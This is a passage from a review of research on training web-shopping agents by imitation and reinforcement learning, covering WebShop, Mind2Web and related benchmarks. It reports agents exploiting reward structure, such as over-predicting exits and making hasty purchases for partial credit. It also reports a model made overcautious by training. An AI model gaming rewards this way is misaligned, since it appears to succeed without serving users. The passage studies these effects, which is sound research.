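In *Customer-R1*, training on rewards alone distorted the mix of actions the model predicted. The test set contained 76 steps at which people typed text and 40 at which they left. The model predicted typing four times, once correctly, and never predicted an exit. Nearly all its other predictions were clicks, with too many on purchase, review and search buttons. Its outcome score of 40.5% is about what a program that always predicted a purchase would get.

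The size of the rewards helps explain this. A correctly predicted exit earned 1 point and a correct click on a purchase button earned 1,000. If those are the only two possibilities, predicting an exit has the higher expected reward only when its probability is above 99.9%. Correct typing earned 2,000 points, but the words had to match exactly, so a model that almost never guessed them would rarely receive the reward. Wang and colleagues found that cloning first largely prevented the problem, since the model then started with a reasonable probability for the rarer actions.

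With other rewards, models drifted towards leaving. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave partial credit for the right type of action and much more for the right button or search text. They state that they aim to model how people tend to behave, not to infer hidden states of mind. Using a larger set of Amazon sessions, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with these results:

| Training | All actions | Clicks | Searches | Exits |
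|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 16.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 49.8% |
| Cloning, then graded rewards | 27.7% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 81.8% |

Most of the improvement came from exits. The figures imply that about 27% of the test steps were exits, so a program that always predicted an exit would match the trained model's overall accuracy almost exactly. A model one-sixth the size also scored 27.7%, by predicting 97% of the exits and little else. When Zhang and colleagues removed the extra reward for difficult actions, the 3B model's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its F1 score for the type of action fell from 31% to 12% because it mostly predicted exits.

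One paper's model never left, while the other's left too readily. The rewards and the mix of test actions explain much of this difference, even if both models had learned the same things about shoppers' goals.

### Comparing whole sessions

Later simulators let the model act for a whole session and compare the result with a real one. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, trained a model called RecVerse on a dataset of 5,274 sessions from a large East Asian shopping site. It sees screenshots and keeps notes on the session and the shopper's apparent preferences. After cloning, reinforcement learning penalises differences in how often the model and the real shopper click, add to the cart and buy:

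penalty = Σ |simulated count − real count| / (real count + 0.1)

The sum covers each type of action. If the real shopper clicked four products and left, a fifth click adds about 0.24 to the penalty, but a purchase adds 10. An assistant that bought a suitable product in that session would therefore score badly.

A second reward covers what the researchers call intent. It compares the categories of the products the model chooses with those the shopper chose, at three levels such as clothing, shoes and sandals. Opening boots when the shopper looked at sandals earns two-thirds of the credit. Their measures of intent consistency include a similar category comparison:

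| Simulator | Category overlap with the real shopper | Add-to-cart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | – | 15.9% |
| Agent4Rec, prompted | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| RecAgent, prompted | 38.3% | 80.1% |
| RecVerse, cloning | 30.0% | 14.1% |
| RecVerse, cloning then rewards | 32.6% | 20.0% |

The two prompted simulators had the highest overlap, but Tang and colleagues attribute this to excessive activity, since an agent that chooses many products will match some of the shopper's choices by chance. Improving one measure during training can also worsen another. Raising the weight of the intent reward from 1 to 1,000 increased the overlap from 28.0% to 32.6%, but the gap between simulated and real session lengths grew from 0.3 steps to 2.8. Human judges still preferred the real session to RecVerse's in 74% of comparisons.

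Intent consistency is closer to the shopper's goal than an exact click match is, because it gives credit for similar products. But it treats the shopper's choices as the goal, so it doesn't measure whether the shopper chose well or why. Some of the overlap could also reflect long-standing tastes, because the dataset includes each person's past clicks and purchases.

*UserArena* extracts a fuller description of the goal. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping site. In their training method, a large language model reads each complete training session and writes a structured record of the shopper's preferences, concerns and criteria for comparing products. The record must not name particular products, actions, exact prices or the outcome, so it can't give away what the shopper did.

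The method starts with two copies of a smaller model already trained on the recordings by cloning. One copy, the student, receives a page and the history, and generates a short rationale and an action. The other, the teacher, also receives the intent record and gives probabilities for each word the student might generate next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with a limit on how much the record can change the teacher's. It also moves the student towards the recorded action. In use, the student doesn't receive the record, so it has to rely on any signs of the intent in the page, profile and history.

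The table compares this student with a version of Customer-R1 that uses the same base model. The two difference scores run from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap:

| Measure | Customer-R1 | Student trained with intent |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action accuracy, averaged over types of action | 31.1% | 32.0% |
| Difference in what people do after viewing a product | 0.195 | 0.016 |
| Difference in how sessions end | 0.281 | 0.039 |
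| Share of a real change in click rate reproduced | 19% | 71% |

For the last row, the site had tested two product rankings on real users. The researchers ran both rankings on 10,000 simulated users and compared the difference in click rates with the real one. GPT-6-Sol, a much newer general model than those in the Amazon study, produced a difference that was 158% of the real one.

The two trained models had nearly the same next-action accuracy but behaved very differently over whole sessions. The intent record's contribution is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that removing any part of their method made at least one measure worse, but the largest loss came from omitting the initial cloning. The record is also a language model's interpretation of the clicks, which no shopper confirmed.

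*SimGym*, from the e-commerce company Shopify, does not try to match individual clicks at all. Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) used each shop's click logs to write short goals, such as looking for running shoes and being ready to buy, and profiles covering price sensitivity and other traits. General language models then shopped with these goals and profiles, without further training. The researchers compared their behaviour before and after design changes in 20 shops with that of real customers:

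| What the simulated shoppers had | Shops where the add-to-cart rate moved in the right direction | Correlation with the real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and profile from the shop's own data | 69% | 0.64 |
| Goal and profile from similar shops | 62% | 0.27 |
| Goal only | 52% | 0.27 |

A stated goal was therefore not enough to predict how customers would respond. The direction figures are uncertain because there were only 20 shops, and guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 of the 20 right about 6% of the time. The correlation is stronger evidence that the profiles helped. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the result does not show that a model can learn goals from clicks.

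### What next-action accuracy says about the goal

A model can infer the shopper's goal and still score badly, because exact matching rejects valid alternatives. In the gift card example, Claude seems to have taken a more direct route than the shopper. A model also can't predict an accidental click. In one test on *OPERA*, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose only from 21.3% to 22.1% when it received the explanations shoppers had given earlier in the session. Explanations were rare, so a small effect was likely. But even knowing exactly what someone wants would not reveal whether they will read the reviews or check the sizes first.

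High accuracy is also poor evidence of such knowledge when common actions are easy to predict, as exits were in *Shop-R1*. An accuracy of 17% may even be better evidence than 27% if it includes more correct product choices. Accuracy reports would therefore be more useful if they separated routine steps from those that depend on the goal, such as choosing between two shirts.

Even on those steps, a model might be relying on a product's popularity or position. Ruling this out requires the test described earlier, which changes the request but keeps the page the same. The test therefore needs instructed demonstrations rather than organic sessions.

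## New instructions and products: the WebShop experiment

Yao and colleagues collected instructed demonstrations in WebShop, the simulated shop where a worker found the white blackout shades described earlier. They trained an agent on about a thousand of these sessions and tested it on 500 new requests. They also removed or changed parts of the agent one at a time, and the results bear on most of the arguments in the previous sections.

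### Requests written from products

The shop contains 1,181,436 products copied from Amazon in five categories: beauty, food, fashion, furniture and electronics. To create each instruction, a paid worker looked at one product and described it to an imaginary shopping assistant without copying the whole title. The worker had to mention at least one attribute, such as "hyaluronic acid", and, if the product had buying options, at least one of those, such as a size or colour. This produced 12,087 instructions, averaging about 16 words each. Yao and colleagues randomly set aside 500 of them for testing and 1,000 for tuning the models.

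Thirteen workers who had passed a qualifying test did the shopping, and 1,012 of their sessions became the training demonstrations. According to their guide, they should reword a search until promising products appeared, and always clicking the first item led to low scores. They were also to judge products by the text alone, so a photograph of blue ankle socks didn't count unless the page also described them that way. The workers were therefore looking for pages whose words matched the request rather than products they would want to own.

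WebShop's search engine is weak. When given the full text of an instruction, it listed the described product on the first page of ten results nearly a third of the time and left it out of all 50 results more than half the time. In the earlier example of 100 sessions, the matching product usually came first, so it was hard to tell whether shoppers chose it for its position or because it matched their goal. The match should come first less often in WebShop, so a clone trained on its recordings should be more likely to learn to use the request.

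### Separate models for searching and clicking

Yao and colleagues divided the cloning between two pretrained language models. BART, which generates text, learned to write searches from 1,421 pairs of instructions and human queries. It receives only the instruction, so its searches can't take account of earlier results. BERT, which converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, learned to click from 9,558 recorded choices. It reads the instruction and the current page, and gives each available button a score S. The probability of a click is then

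π(button | page, instruction) = exp(S(button)) / Σ exp(S(b))

where the sum covers every button b on the page. Training minimises the cloning loss described earlier. When the agent shops, it picks one of BART's five best queries at random and then samples its clicks, so it presses a button with a probability of 30% about 30% of the time.

The demonstrators opened fewer than 9,558 products, under 1% of the catalogue, so remembering particular products would not have helped the clone much with new requests. It needed a general rule connecting the request to the page, although that rule could be as shallow as choosing whatever shares the most words with the request.

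### Scoring a purchase

A program scores each purchase from 0 to 1:

score = type × (attributes matched + options matched + price) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Price" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. "Type" is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the product's title and category match those of the product the instruction was based on.

Suppose an agent is asked to buy large, blue eye patches with hyaluronic acid, suitable for dark circles, for under $20. The request contains two attributes, two options and a price limit. The agent buys large patches with both attributes for $12, but in gold. The product type is right, so the type score is 1 and the total is 1 × (2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. If the product's title had so little in common with the target's that the type score was 0.1, the total would be 0.08. Neither purchase would count as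 a success, because only a score of 1 does.

The score only approximates whether a purchase meets the request, because it depends largely on matching text. To check it, Yao and colleagues rescored 100 purchases by average workers and 100 by experts by hand, giving credit for synonyms. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average workers' score rose only from 74.9 to 76.3, while the experts' rose from 81.5 to 89.9. The correlation between the automatic and human scores was 0.86 for the average workers and 0.77 for the experts. A follow-up paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, introduced a scoring program that recognises synonyms and raised the automatic score to 87.7. *AcCoRD* (2026), which uses WebShop to test how agents find out what users want, replaced text matching with a language model's judgement so that "XL" and "x-large" would count as the same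 size.

The original program therefore scores people too low, especially skilled ones. Nobody rescored the clone's WebShop purchases by hand, so the gap between the clone and the experts could be somewhat larger or smaller than published.

### Better options, similar products

Yao and colleagues compared the clone with a simple rule that uses the full instruction as the search query, opens the first result and buys it without choosing any options. They also trained the clone further by reinforcement learning, with the purchase score as the reward. The human experts are the seven best-performing workers.

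| Measure | Rule | Clone | Clone, then rewards | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9.6% | 29.1% | 28.7% | 59.6% |
| Average score, out of 100 | 45.6 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 82.1 |
| Attribute score | 66.6 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 81.8 |
| Option score | 0.0 | 45.2 | 38.9 | 73.9 |
| Type score | 80.5 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Price score | 86.0 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 97.7 |
| Pages visited per session | 3.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
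| Products opened per session | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The clone succeeded three times as often as the rule, mostly because it chose options. The rule never chooses any, so it can succeed only when the request doesn't require one. The clone's higher success rate seems to favour the view that imitation can transfer the goal, but it scored less than three points higher than the rule on attributes and two points lower on price. It apparently chose only slightly better products than the first result of a crude search.

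A fairer baseline would open the first result and then select the options whose words best match the request. Yao and colleagues did not test this baseline or report how often randomly chosen options would be right. The clone probably learned to use the instruction when choosing a size or colour, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that it used the instruction to choose between products.

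Its sessions looked fairly human. It searched 1.3 times on average, compared with 1.4 for the experts, and opened almost as many products, but it succeeded half as often. An agent that had copied the pattern of clicks would produce such results, but so would one that was trying to meet the request and read product pages badly.

### Good searches, poor choices

To find out whether searching or choosing was limiting the agent's performance, Yao and colleagues built a choice oracle, a program with access to the score each purchase would receive. Given a search, it tries every product in the results with all the available options and buys the combination with the highest score. This takes more than a hundred steps per task.

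| Search given to the oracle | Oracle's success rate | Success rate of the shopper who used such searches |
|---|---|---|
| The full instruction | 52.6% | 9.6% (rule) |
| The clone's best query | 57.6% | 29.1% (clone) |
| The experts' first query | 57.9% | – |
| The experts' last query | 61.0% | 59.6% (experts) |

The clone's queries were about as useful as the experts' first attempts. In more than half of the tasks, the clone's queries led to a product that met every requirement, but the clone bought such a product only about half as often as the oracle did. The experts did so almost as often as the oracle. Learning to write queries contributed little to the clone's success rate, which fell only to 26.3% when the clone searched for the full instruction instead.

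The experts seem to have been better than the clone at recognising a promising product in the list of results. They did not open many more pages, so the main difference is unlikely to be that the clone stopped searching too early. This suggests that the clone lacked skill, although an agent that chose products partly by position or popularity would also miss suitable ones.

The gap in option scores (45.2 against 73.9) has the same two explanations. The item page lists the available options, so the agent doesn't need to explore to find the right one. A clone that had learned only that people press some option before buying would often press the wrong one. But a clone looking for the requested size could also fail because it didn't recognise 66"w x 66"h as 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. Yao and colleagues attribute some errors to such differences in wording.

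Newer agents have similar trouble. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that improves agents by adjusting their prompts and tools. Among its WebShop failures, 46% involved the wrong product and 17% involved colours, with some agents treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible. Matching requests to sellers' labels therefore seems hard even for agents built differently. The clone's mistakes could show which explanation applies to it. Choosing "wine" when the request said "burgundy" would suggest a reading problem, whereas choosing the colour that came first regardless of the request would suggest a surface pattern.

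### Without language pretraining

When Yao and colleagues replaced BERT's pretrained weights with random ones and trained it on the same clicks, the agent's success rate fell from 29.1% to 10.6%. Its average score was 45.8, almost the same as the rule's. The agent still wrote its searches with the pretrained BART, so the drop came from its clicks.

This fits the weaker version of the view that imitation can transfer the goal, in which pretraining supplies the understanding. But pretraining alone wasn't enough. An agent that started from the pretrained BERT and learned by reinforcement learning, without cloning, did far worse than the clone. Yao and colleagues suggest that shopping was too different from BERT's pretraining language tasks for the agent to manage without demonstrations.

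But 9,558 clicks are very few for a network that must learn English from scratch. It would probably have struggled with any pattern that involved reading, whether or not the pattern served the shopper's goal. Under the stronger version of the view, an agent without pretraining will follow requests if it trains on enough varied sessions. About a thousand sessions are too few to test that.

Removing pictures lowered the clone's success rate only slightly, from 29.0% to 28.4%. This might be expected, since both the score and the demonstrators' guide relied on text.

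### Memory and the most probable click

The standard clone receives the current page and the instruction, but no record of its earlier actions. When Yao and colleagues added the previous page and the last five actions to the input in one variant, the average score fell from 59.9 to 57.3.

The copycat problem could explain a fall like this, but Yao and colleagues did not report whether the agent became more repetitive, and there are more mundane explanations. The extra text gave the model more to learn, while the number of clicks it learned from stayed the same. The fall of 2.6 points is also not much larger than the variation between training runs of the standard clone, which had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

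In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) condensed the past into a short summary of the agent's current search, the product it was viewing, the options it had chosen and those it still needed to choose. After cloning and reinforcement learning, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 76.8% of WebShop tasks. Qwen3-8B is a much stronger language model than BERT, so the summary can't explain all of this success. A separate program also wrote the summary, and by listing the missing options, it partly kept track of the goal for the agent.

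The clone's performance dropped more when it always took the most probable click instead of sampling. In these runs, its average score fell from 60.6 to 45.1 and its success rate from 29.0% to 24.9%. On the surface view, this might be because the most probable click is the one people usually made on similar pages, which is not always the one the request requires.

Yao and colleagues observed that the agent could get stuck moving back and forth between pages. An agent with no memory that always takes its most probable click will do the same thing each time it returns to a page. Suppose the most probable button on an item page is "back to search", with a probability of 40%. An agent that samples its clicks from the probabilities has about a 6% chance of pressing it on three visits in a row (0.4³ = 0.064), but an agent that takes the most probable click will press it every time.

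The scores are consistent with such loops. Among unsuccessful sessions, the average score fell from about 44 to 27, which could happen if many sessions that would have earned partial credit ended without a purchase. Loops also appear among the early failures in *HarnessX*, where agents kept rewording their searches or paging through results. Sampling may have improved the clone's performance by helping it escape loops, and escaping them has little to do with whether it understood the request.

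### Partial credit and shorter sessions

Reinforcement learning raised the clone's average score from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate barely changed. The agent also became hastier: in every test session, it searched exactly once, opened exactly one product and visited no more than five pages. Its attribute, type and price scores improved, while its option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

In the blackout shades task, this agent searched for shades 65 inches wide instead of 66, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size or colour. The purchase scored 0.2.

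The scoring formula may explain part of the change. In the eye patch example, an agent that finds the right product but ignores both options still earns 0.6. Training on such scores can reward an agent for quickly finding roughly the right product, even if the purchase fails. Yao and colleagues also suspect that the agent explored too little during training, and they suggest rewarding exploration. If the agent rarely tried the longer sequences of actions that lead to a perfect score, it had little chance to learn their value.

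A reward based on the request therefore didn't make this agent pursue every part of the request. The clone had chosen options more accurately before reinforcement learning began, so imitation alone can't explain the failure.

### Impatient demonstrators and familiar requests

Eight of the 13 human workers took part in the final test, and together they succeeded in half of the tasks. Even among the experts, individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. The least successful expert had an average score of 45.8, almost the same as the score of the rule that always bought the first result.

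One worker had to find a stained-glass wall lamp with a bronze finish for under $190. They searched once, opened a lamp, chose an option and bought it, scoring 0.33. Another had to find a lead-free jar candle and bought the first one they opened, scoring 0.03. Yao and colleagues describe this as impatience. Better workers noticed when an option was missing and went back to refine the search.

Yao and colleagues drew the training data from all 1,012 sessions, apparently including the failures, so the clone learned from impatient purchases as well as careful ones. The impatient purchases can explain only part of its poor performance. If the training sessions resembled the test sessions, a perfect copy of the workers would have succeeded about half the time, but the clone succeeded only 29% of the time.

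The test requests were also similar to the training requests. Because the split was random, both sets came from the same writers, five product categories and shop. The results therefore show how the clone handled new requests of a familiar kind, mostly for products it had not seen. Yao and colleagues suggest splitting the data by product category as a harder test.

Another problem is that workers wrote the instructions while looking at the product, so the request and the product's page are likely to share words. A clone could do fairly well by choosing the product and options whose wording best matches the request. Yao and colleagues also warn that an agent might use an unusual option, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", to identify the product and ignore the rest of the request.

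A request for a shirt in any colour except white would show whether a clone merely matches words, since a clone that does would pick white. The people who wrote WebShop's instructions had little reason to include such exclusions, because they were describing a product in front of them.

### Amazon and eBay without retraining

Yao and colleagues then ran the agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites with 100 of the test instructions and no further training. They scored the purchases by hand and also hired workers to do the same tasks.

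| Shopper | Success on Amazon | Success on eBay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 19% | 7% |
| Clone | 27% | 21% |
| Clone, then rewards | 25% | 21% |
| Human workers | 65% | 40% |

The clone did nearly as well on Amazon as in WebShop, and on eBay its success rate fell less than the workers' did. What it had learned did not depend on WebShop's search engine or exact catalogue. With only 100 tasks, the clone's eight-point lead over the rule on Amazon could easily be due to chance, though its 14-point lead on eBay is less likely to be.

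Moving from WebShop to the real sites was a smaller change for the agent than it would be for a person. A program converted each page into WebShop's plain-text format and translated the agent's choices back into web addresses, so the agent didn't have to handle a new layout. WebShop's products had also come from Amazon. eBay was a greater change because it doesn't allow some of WebShop's product types, such as certain foods.

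The rule's poor result on eBay may exaggerate the clone's advantage there. The rule always searched for the entire instruction, and eBay's search engine sometimes found nothing for long queries. The clone could write shorter ones. It scored much higher than the rule for product type (85.1 against 49.0) but slightly lower for attributes (60.2 against 62.3), so much of the difference may come from whether the search found any relevant products.

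In one Amazon session, the clone had the same request for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. It searched, opened some blinds measuring 36 by 64 inches, looked at their features and went back. It searched again, opened a six-pack of shades measuring 36 by 72 inches, chose a white version and bought it. The sequence resembles the human demonstration described earlier, except that the human also selected the right size.

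The clone's second search can't have been a correction, though it looks like one, because BART receives only the instruction, not the results of the first search. The new query used almost the same words as the first, whereas the human had shortened the measurements to "66 x 66". In this session, the clone reproduced a false start and a second search, but its second search did not serve the purpose that the human's seems to have served.

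### Changing or hiding the request

No published experiment appears to have tested how swapping the request, shuffling the results or hiding the goal changes the choices of a shopping agent cloned from human purchases. Researchers have run related tests on other kinds of agents.

The closest comes from Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, who trained agents by reinforcement learning in WebShop and other environments. They compared the agent's probabilities for its next action when it had the goal and the session's history with its probabilities when it saw only the current page and general instructions. The difference is

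D = Σ π(action | page, goal, history) × log [π(action | page, goal, history) / π(action | page)]

where the sum covers the possible actions. An agent that always favours the first listing to the same degree has a D of zero, because hiding the goal doesn't change its choices. Suppose another agent chooses the matching product out of five with a probability of 90% when it knows the goal, and picks evenly among the five when it doesn't. Its D is about 1.15, using natural logarithms.

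Qi and colleagues found that agents tended to rely less on the goal and history, and to choose worse actions, at steps where their confidence was unusual for that page. Adding a reward for a larger D at these steps raised the WebShop success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 65.0% to 69.0%. The rate rose to 66.6% when they hid only the goal to calculate D, and to 68.2% when they hid only the history. Agents trained on the results of their purchases can therefore also lose track of the request.

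D is hard to interpret at a single step. When the right options are already selected, "buy" may be the obvious next click with or without the goal. A large D shows that the agent responds to the request or the history, but the response may be wrong. The experimenter must also remove every copy of the request. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that WebShop originally displayed the request on its web pages, so deleting it only from the prompt might not hide it.

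Other researchers change the request instead of hiding it. In *DynaRev* (2026), the user corrects the instruction while the agent is working, and a judge checks whether any of the agent's next one to three actions serve the new instruction. Continuing the old task counts as a failure. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes requests that contradict the page, such as one for an item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03. The agent should stop, but a shopping clone that had learned only the usual route to the checkout would probably buy the item anyway.

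Studies that reorder products have mainly used general models working from prompts. Buecheler and colleagues tested an agent on 14,976 choices between two products. It chose the first option 56.3% of the time, and about 65% when the descriptions gave it little reason to prefer either. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position and prioritize price reduced the effect of position but did not eliminate it.

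*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a test with three identical businesses in different positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third building contractor 66.7% of the time. Researchers often train shopping clones from small models, so the clones may start with a strong position bias.

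WebShop's item pages would suit the test described earlier, in which the request changes but the page stays the same. Each page lists the available colours, so the right click is known in advance and no new product is needed. If a page offers four colours and the researcher requests each in turn, a clone that always picks the same colour will be right a quarter of the time, while one that uses the request should do much better, at least where the seller's labels are easy to read. Repeating the comparison with labels such as "wine" would show how much of the remaining error comes from misreading labels.

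## New product categories, websites and domains

WebShop's test requests closely resembled its training requests. Larger changes test more rigorously what a clone has learned, but the results are harder to interpret. A new product category brings new words, and a new website brings new menus and layouts as well. A clone that fails on an unfamiliar site may have the wrong goal or may only lack the skill to use the new pages.

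### Demonstrations from one product category

Fereidouni, Mosharrof and Siddique (2024), in *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions*, varied which WebShop categories the demonstrations came from. Their agent, GLAINTEL, used Flan-T5-large, a small language model that read the request, the current page and the previous page. Some versions imitated all 1,010 human demonstrations, some imitated the 169 to 224 from a single category, and others had none. The researchers then trained most versions further by reinforcement learning, with the purchase score as the reward. The table shows success rates on requests from all five categories:

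| Demonstrations | No reinforcement learning | After 500,000 steps of it | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| One category (average of five versions) | 31.2% | 45.2% | 46.4% |
| All five categories | 37.1% | 47.0% | 49.6% |

In WebShop, between 85% and 96% of each product category's attributes appear in no other category, so an agent trained to imitate grocery sessions had seen few of the features that fashion requests mention. Even so, agents trained on a single category succeeded three times as often as the untrained model. They also did slightly better than the original WebShop imitation agent (29.1%), which learned from demonstrations in every category but used weaker language models.

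Each clone's test included the category it was trained on, and the results are not broken down by category. But the clones must have learned something that worked in other categories. Even if each category supplied a fifth of the test requests and a clone matched the human experts' 60% in its own category, it would have needed about 24% success in the other four to average 31%. The six-point gap between these clones and the one trained on all the demonstrations may not come from unfamiliar products, since the single-category clones were trained on only about a fifth as many sessions.

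After a million steps of reinforcement learning, demonstrations from all categories still added seven points to the success rate, and those from one category added nearly four. Both gains had been larger at 500,000 steps, so reinforcement learning gradually replaced some of the benefit of the demonstrations. Because reinforcement learning covered all five categories, only the column without it shows how the agent performs on products it was not trained on.

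These results suggest that the clones had not memorised products. They are weaker evidence that the clones pursued the request, because WebShop's pages work the same way in every category, and knowing how to search, open a product and choose options helps with groceries and shirts alike. The full version of GLAINTEL also succeeded in 53% of 100 tasks on eBay without further training, compared with 24% for WebShop's own agent trained by cloning and then with rewards.

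### New tasks, websites and domains in Mind2Web

Mind2Web, which Deng, Gu and colleagues published in 2023, covers many real websites, including some that are not shops. It has 1,009 training tasks from 73 websites and three test sets. The first has 177 new tasks on the training websites. The second has 142 tasks on 10 new websites that offer familiar kinds of service. The third has 694 tasks on 53 websites in new domains, meaning kinds of service missing from the training data. For an agent trained only on clothes shops, another clothes shop would be a new website, and a car rental site would be in a new domain.

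The main measure, step success, is a form of next-action accuracy. The model must choose the recorded page element and operation, including any text to type. It works from saved pages, so its mistakes don't affect the pages it sees next.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Discrimination*, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on Mind2Web. They argue that ordinary cloning teaches a model what to click but not what to avoid. Their example is a clone that selects an iPhone 17 Pro when the request is for an iPhone 16 Pro. They added three kinds of training example:

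- **Distractors.** For each recorded click, a program finds the 20 elements on the page that most resemble the right one in their text and their place in the page's structure. The model has to tell them apart.
- **Impossible requests.** The page stays the same, but the request changes to something the page does not offer, such as an iPhone 17 when only the 16 is available. The model must answer that nothing fits.
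- **Synthetic tasks.** One language model wrote tasks for artificial web pages, and another checked them, which yielded 290,000 examples with a wide range of layouts.

After cloning on this larger set, a further stage made the model's own wrong answers less probable than the recorded ones. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the recorded action, as in *Customer-R1*. The table compares the results with those of two general models that worked only from a prompt:

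| Model | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned on Mind2Web's recordings | 38.8% | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| Cloned with distractors and impossible requests | 45.6% | 38.6% | 41.9% |
| Cloned with synthetic tasks as well | 53.1% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Then trained against its own errors | 55.5% | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| Then rewarded for matching recorded actions | 60.2% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
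| GPT-4.5, prompted | 44.6% | 40.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude 4.5, prompted | 43.7% | 38.7% | 41.8% |

The ordinary clone did five points worse on new websites than on familiar ones. GPT-4.5 dropped by 4.4 points and Claude 4.5 by 5.0, although Peng and colleagues had not trained either of them on the recordings. The clone's drop may therefore reflect harder tasks on the new websites rather than its imitation of particular sites. Nearly every model in the table did better on the new domains than on the new websites, even though the new domains should be the most difficult test.

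The full method improved performance in every setting, but the final model's step success was still 8.1 points lower on new websites than on familiar ones. The relative drop was about the same as for the ordinary clone, since both models kept about 87% of their step success on new websites. On new domains, the final model kept 97%.

The impossible requests come close to the varied recordings argued for earlier, in which the same page appears with different instructions and different right answers. A model cannot tell that a request is impossible without comparing it with the page. Adding these examples together with the distractors raised step success by five to seven points in all three tests. Because the main comparison adds both kinds at once, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading the request and how much from recognising page elements. In a separate experiment, too many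 impossible requests made the model overcautious.

### Better prediction without better performance

Mind2Web scores predictions, so its results are informative about shopping only if better predictions lead to more completed tasks. *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, found that they do not always. The researchers collected successful trajectories from two large language models doing routine tasks in office software, such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate these trajectories. During training, they tracked both the probability it gave to the larger models' actions and how often it succeeded when acting on its own.

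The researchers repeated the training with several learning rates, which determine how much the model changes at each step. On new versions of familiar tasks, the best agent came from the learning rate that gave the least accurate predictions of the recorded actions. On entirely new tasks, all the models predicted the recorded actions about equally well, but one had almost lost the ability to complete tasks.

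That model performed best after 5,120 training examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task, probably by luck. Whenever the task was to change the current user, it first clicked an element labelled "a324". This click came from an example in the prompt that was there only to show the answer format. The model had also stopped writing out its reasoning before acting.

Caccia and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached situations the demonstrations did not cover, or may have forgotten how to reason. Compounding errors can't explain a wrong first click, because the agent has not yet made a mistake. Forgetting is a better explanation, and so is learning a surface pattern, since the sample click was a fixed part of the prompt. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in games when the prompts never changed.

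Imitation still helped when all the training examples included written reasoning, raising the success rate nearly 15 points above the original model's. The demonstrators were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitating human clicks would cause the same problems.

### Choosing which steps to imitate

Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, let agents act for themselves on websites that were absent from the training data. Their main training set, AgentTrek, contains 52,000 steps from trajectories that other researchers had generated from web tutorials. WEASEL keeps about a fifth of the steps. From each trajectory, it selects a small set J with a high value of

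Σ Φ(j) + λ Σ D(i, j)

The first sum covers the steps in J, and Φ measures how closely the text of a step's page resembles the request. The second sum covers pairs of steps, and D measures how much they differ, either in their pages or in the reasoning and action that followed. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums and was 1 in the experiments. The method therefore favours steps that are related to the request but unlike one another. Knowing the request may also help most to predict the action at these steps, though the researchers did not measure this.

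The table shows success rates on two sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite uses working copies of websites, and the WorkArena figures are for its simpler office tasks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B, WorkArena | Qwen3-8B, WebArena-Lite | Qwen3-8B, WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 4.8% | 16.4% | 35.2% |
| All 52,000 steps | 10.9% | 12.1% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 random steps | 9.1% | 9.8% | 16.5% | 33.9% |
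| 10,000 steps chosen by WEASEL | 14.5% | 12.4% | 21.2% | 38.8% |

Ordinary cloning roughly doubled the weaker model's success rate on unfamiliar sites but barely changed the stronger model's. A model that can already use websites may gain little from more examples of ordinary browsing. WEASEL did better with a fifth of the data, but the best agent still failed almost four in five WebArena-Lite tasks.

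Besides selecting steps, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the trajectories for Qwen3-8B with reasoning that the model wrote itself. Selection alone raised the model's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 16.4% to 17.0%, and new reasoning with randomly chosen steps raised it to 18.2%. Combining selection with the new reasoning raised it to 21.2%.

WEASEL also shortens each training page to the part around the correct element. This saves computation, but the correct element is then usually in the middle of what remains, which is a surface pattern the agent could learn. Nobody can shorten pages this way when the agent is in use, because the correct element is unknown. When Qwen3-8B was trained on all 52,000 shortened pages, its WorkArena success rate fell to 15.5%, less than half its rate with full pages. A learned preference for the middle could explain this, but the researchers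 did not test for one, and Qwen2.5-7B showed no such fall on WorkArena.

### Practising single skills

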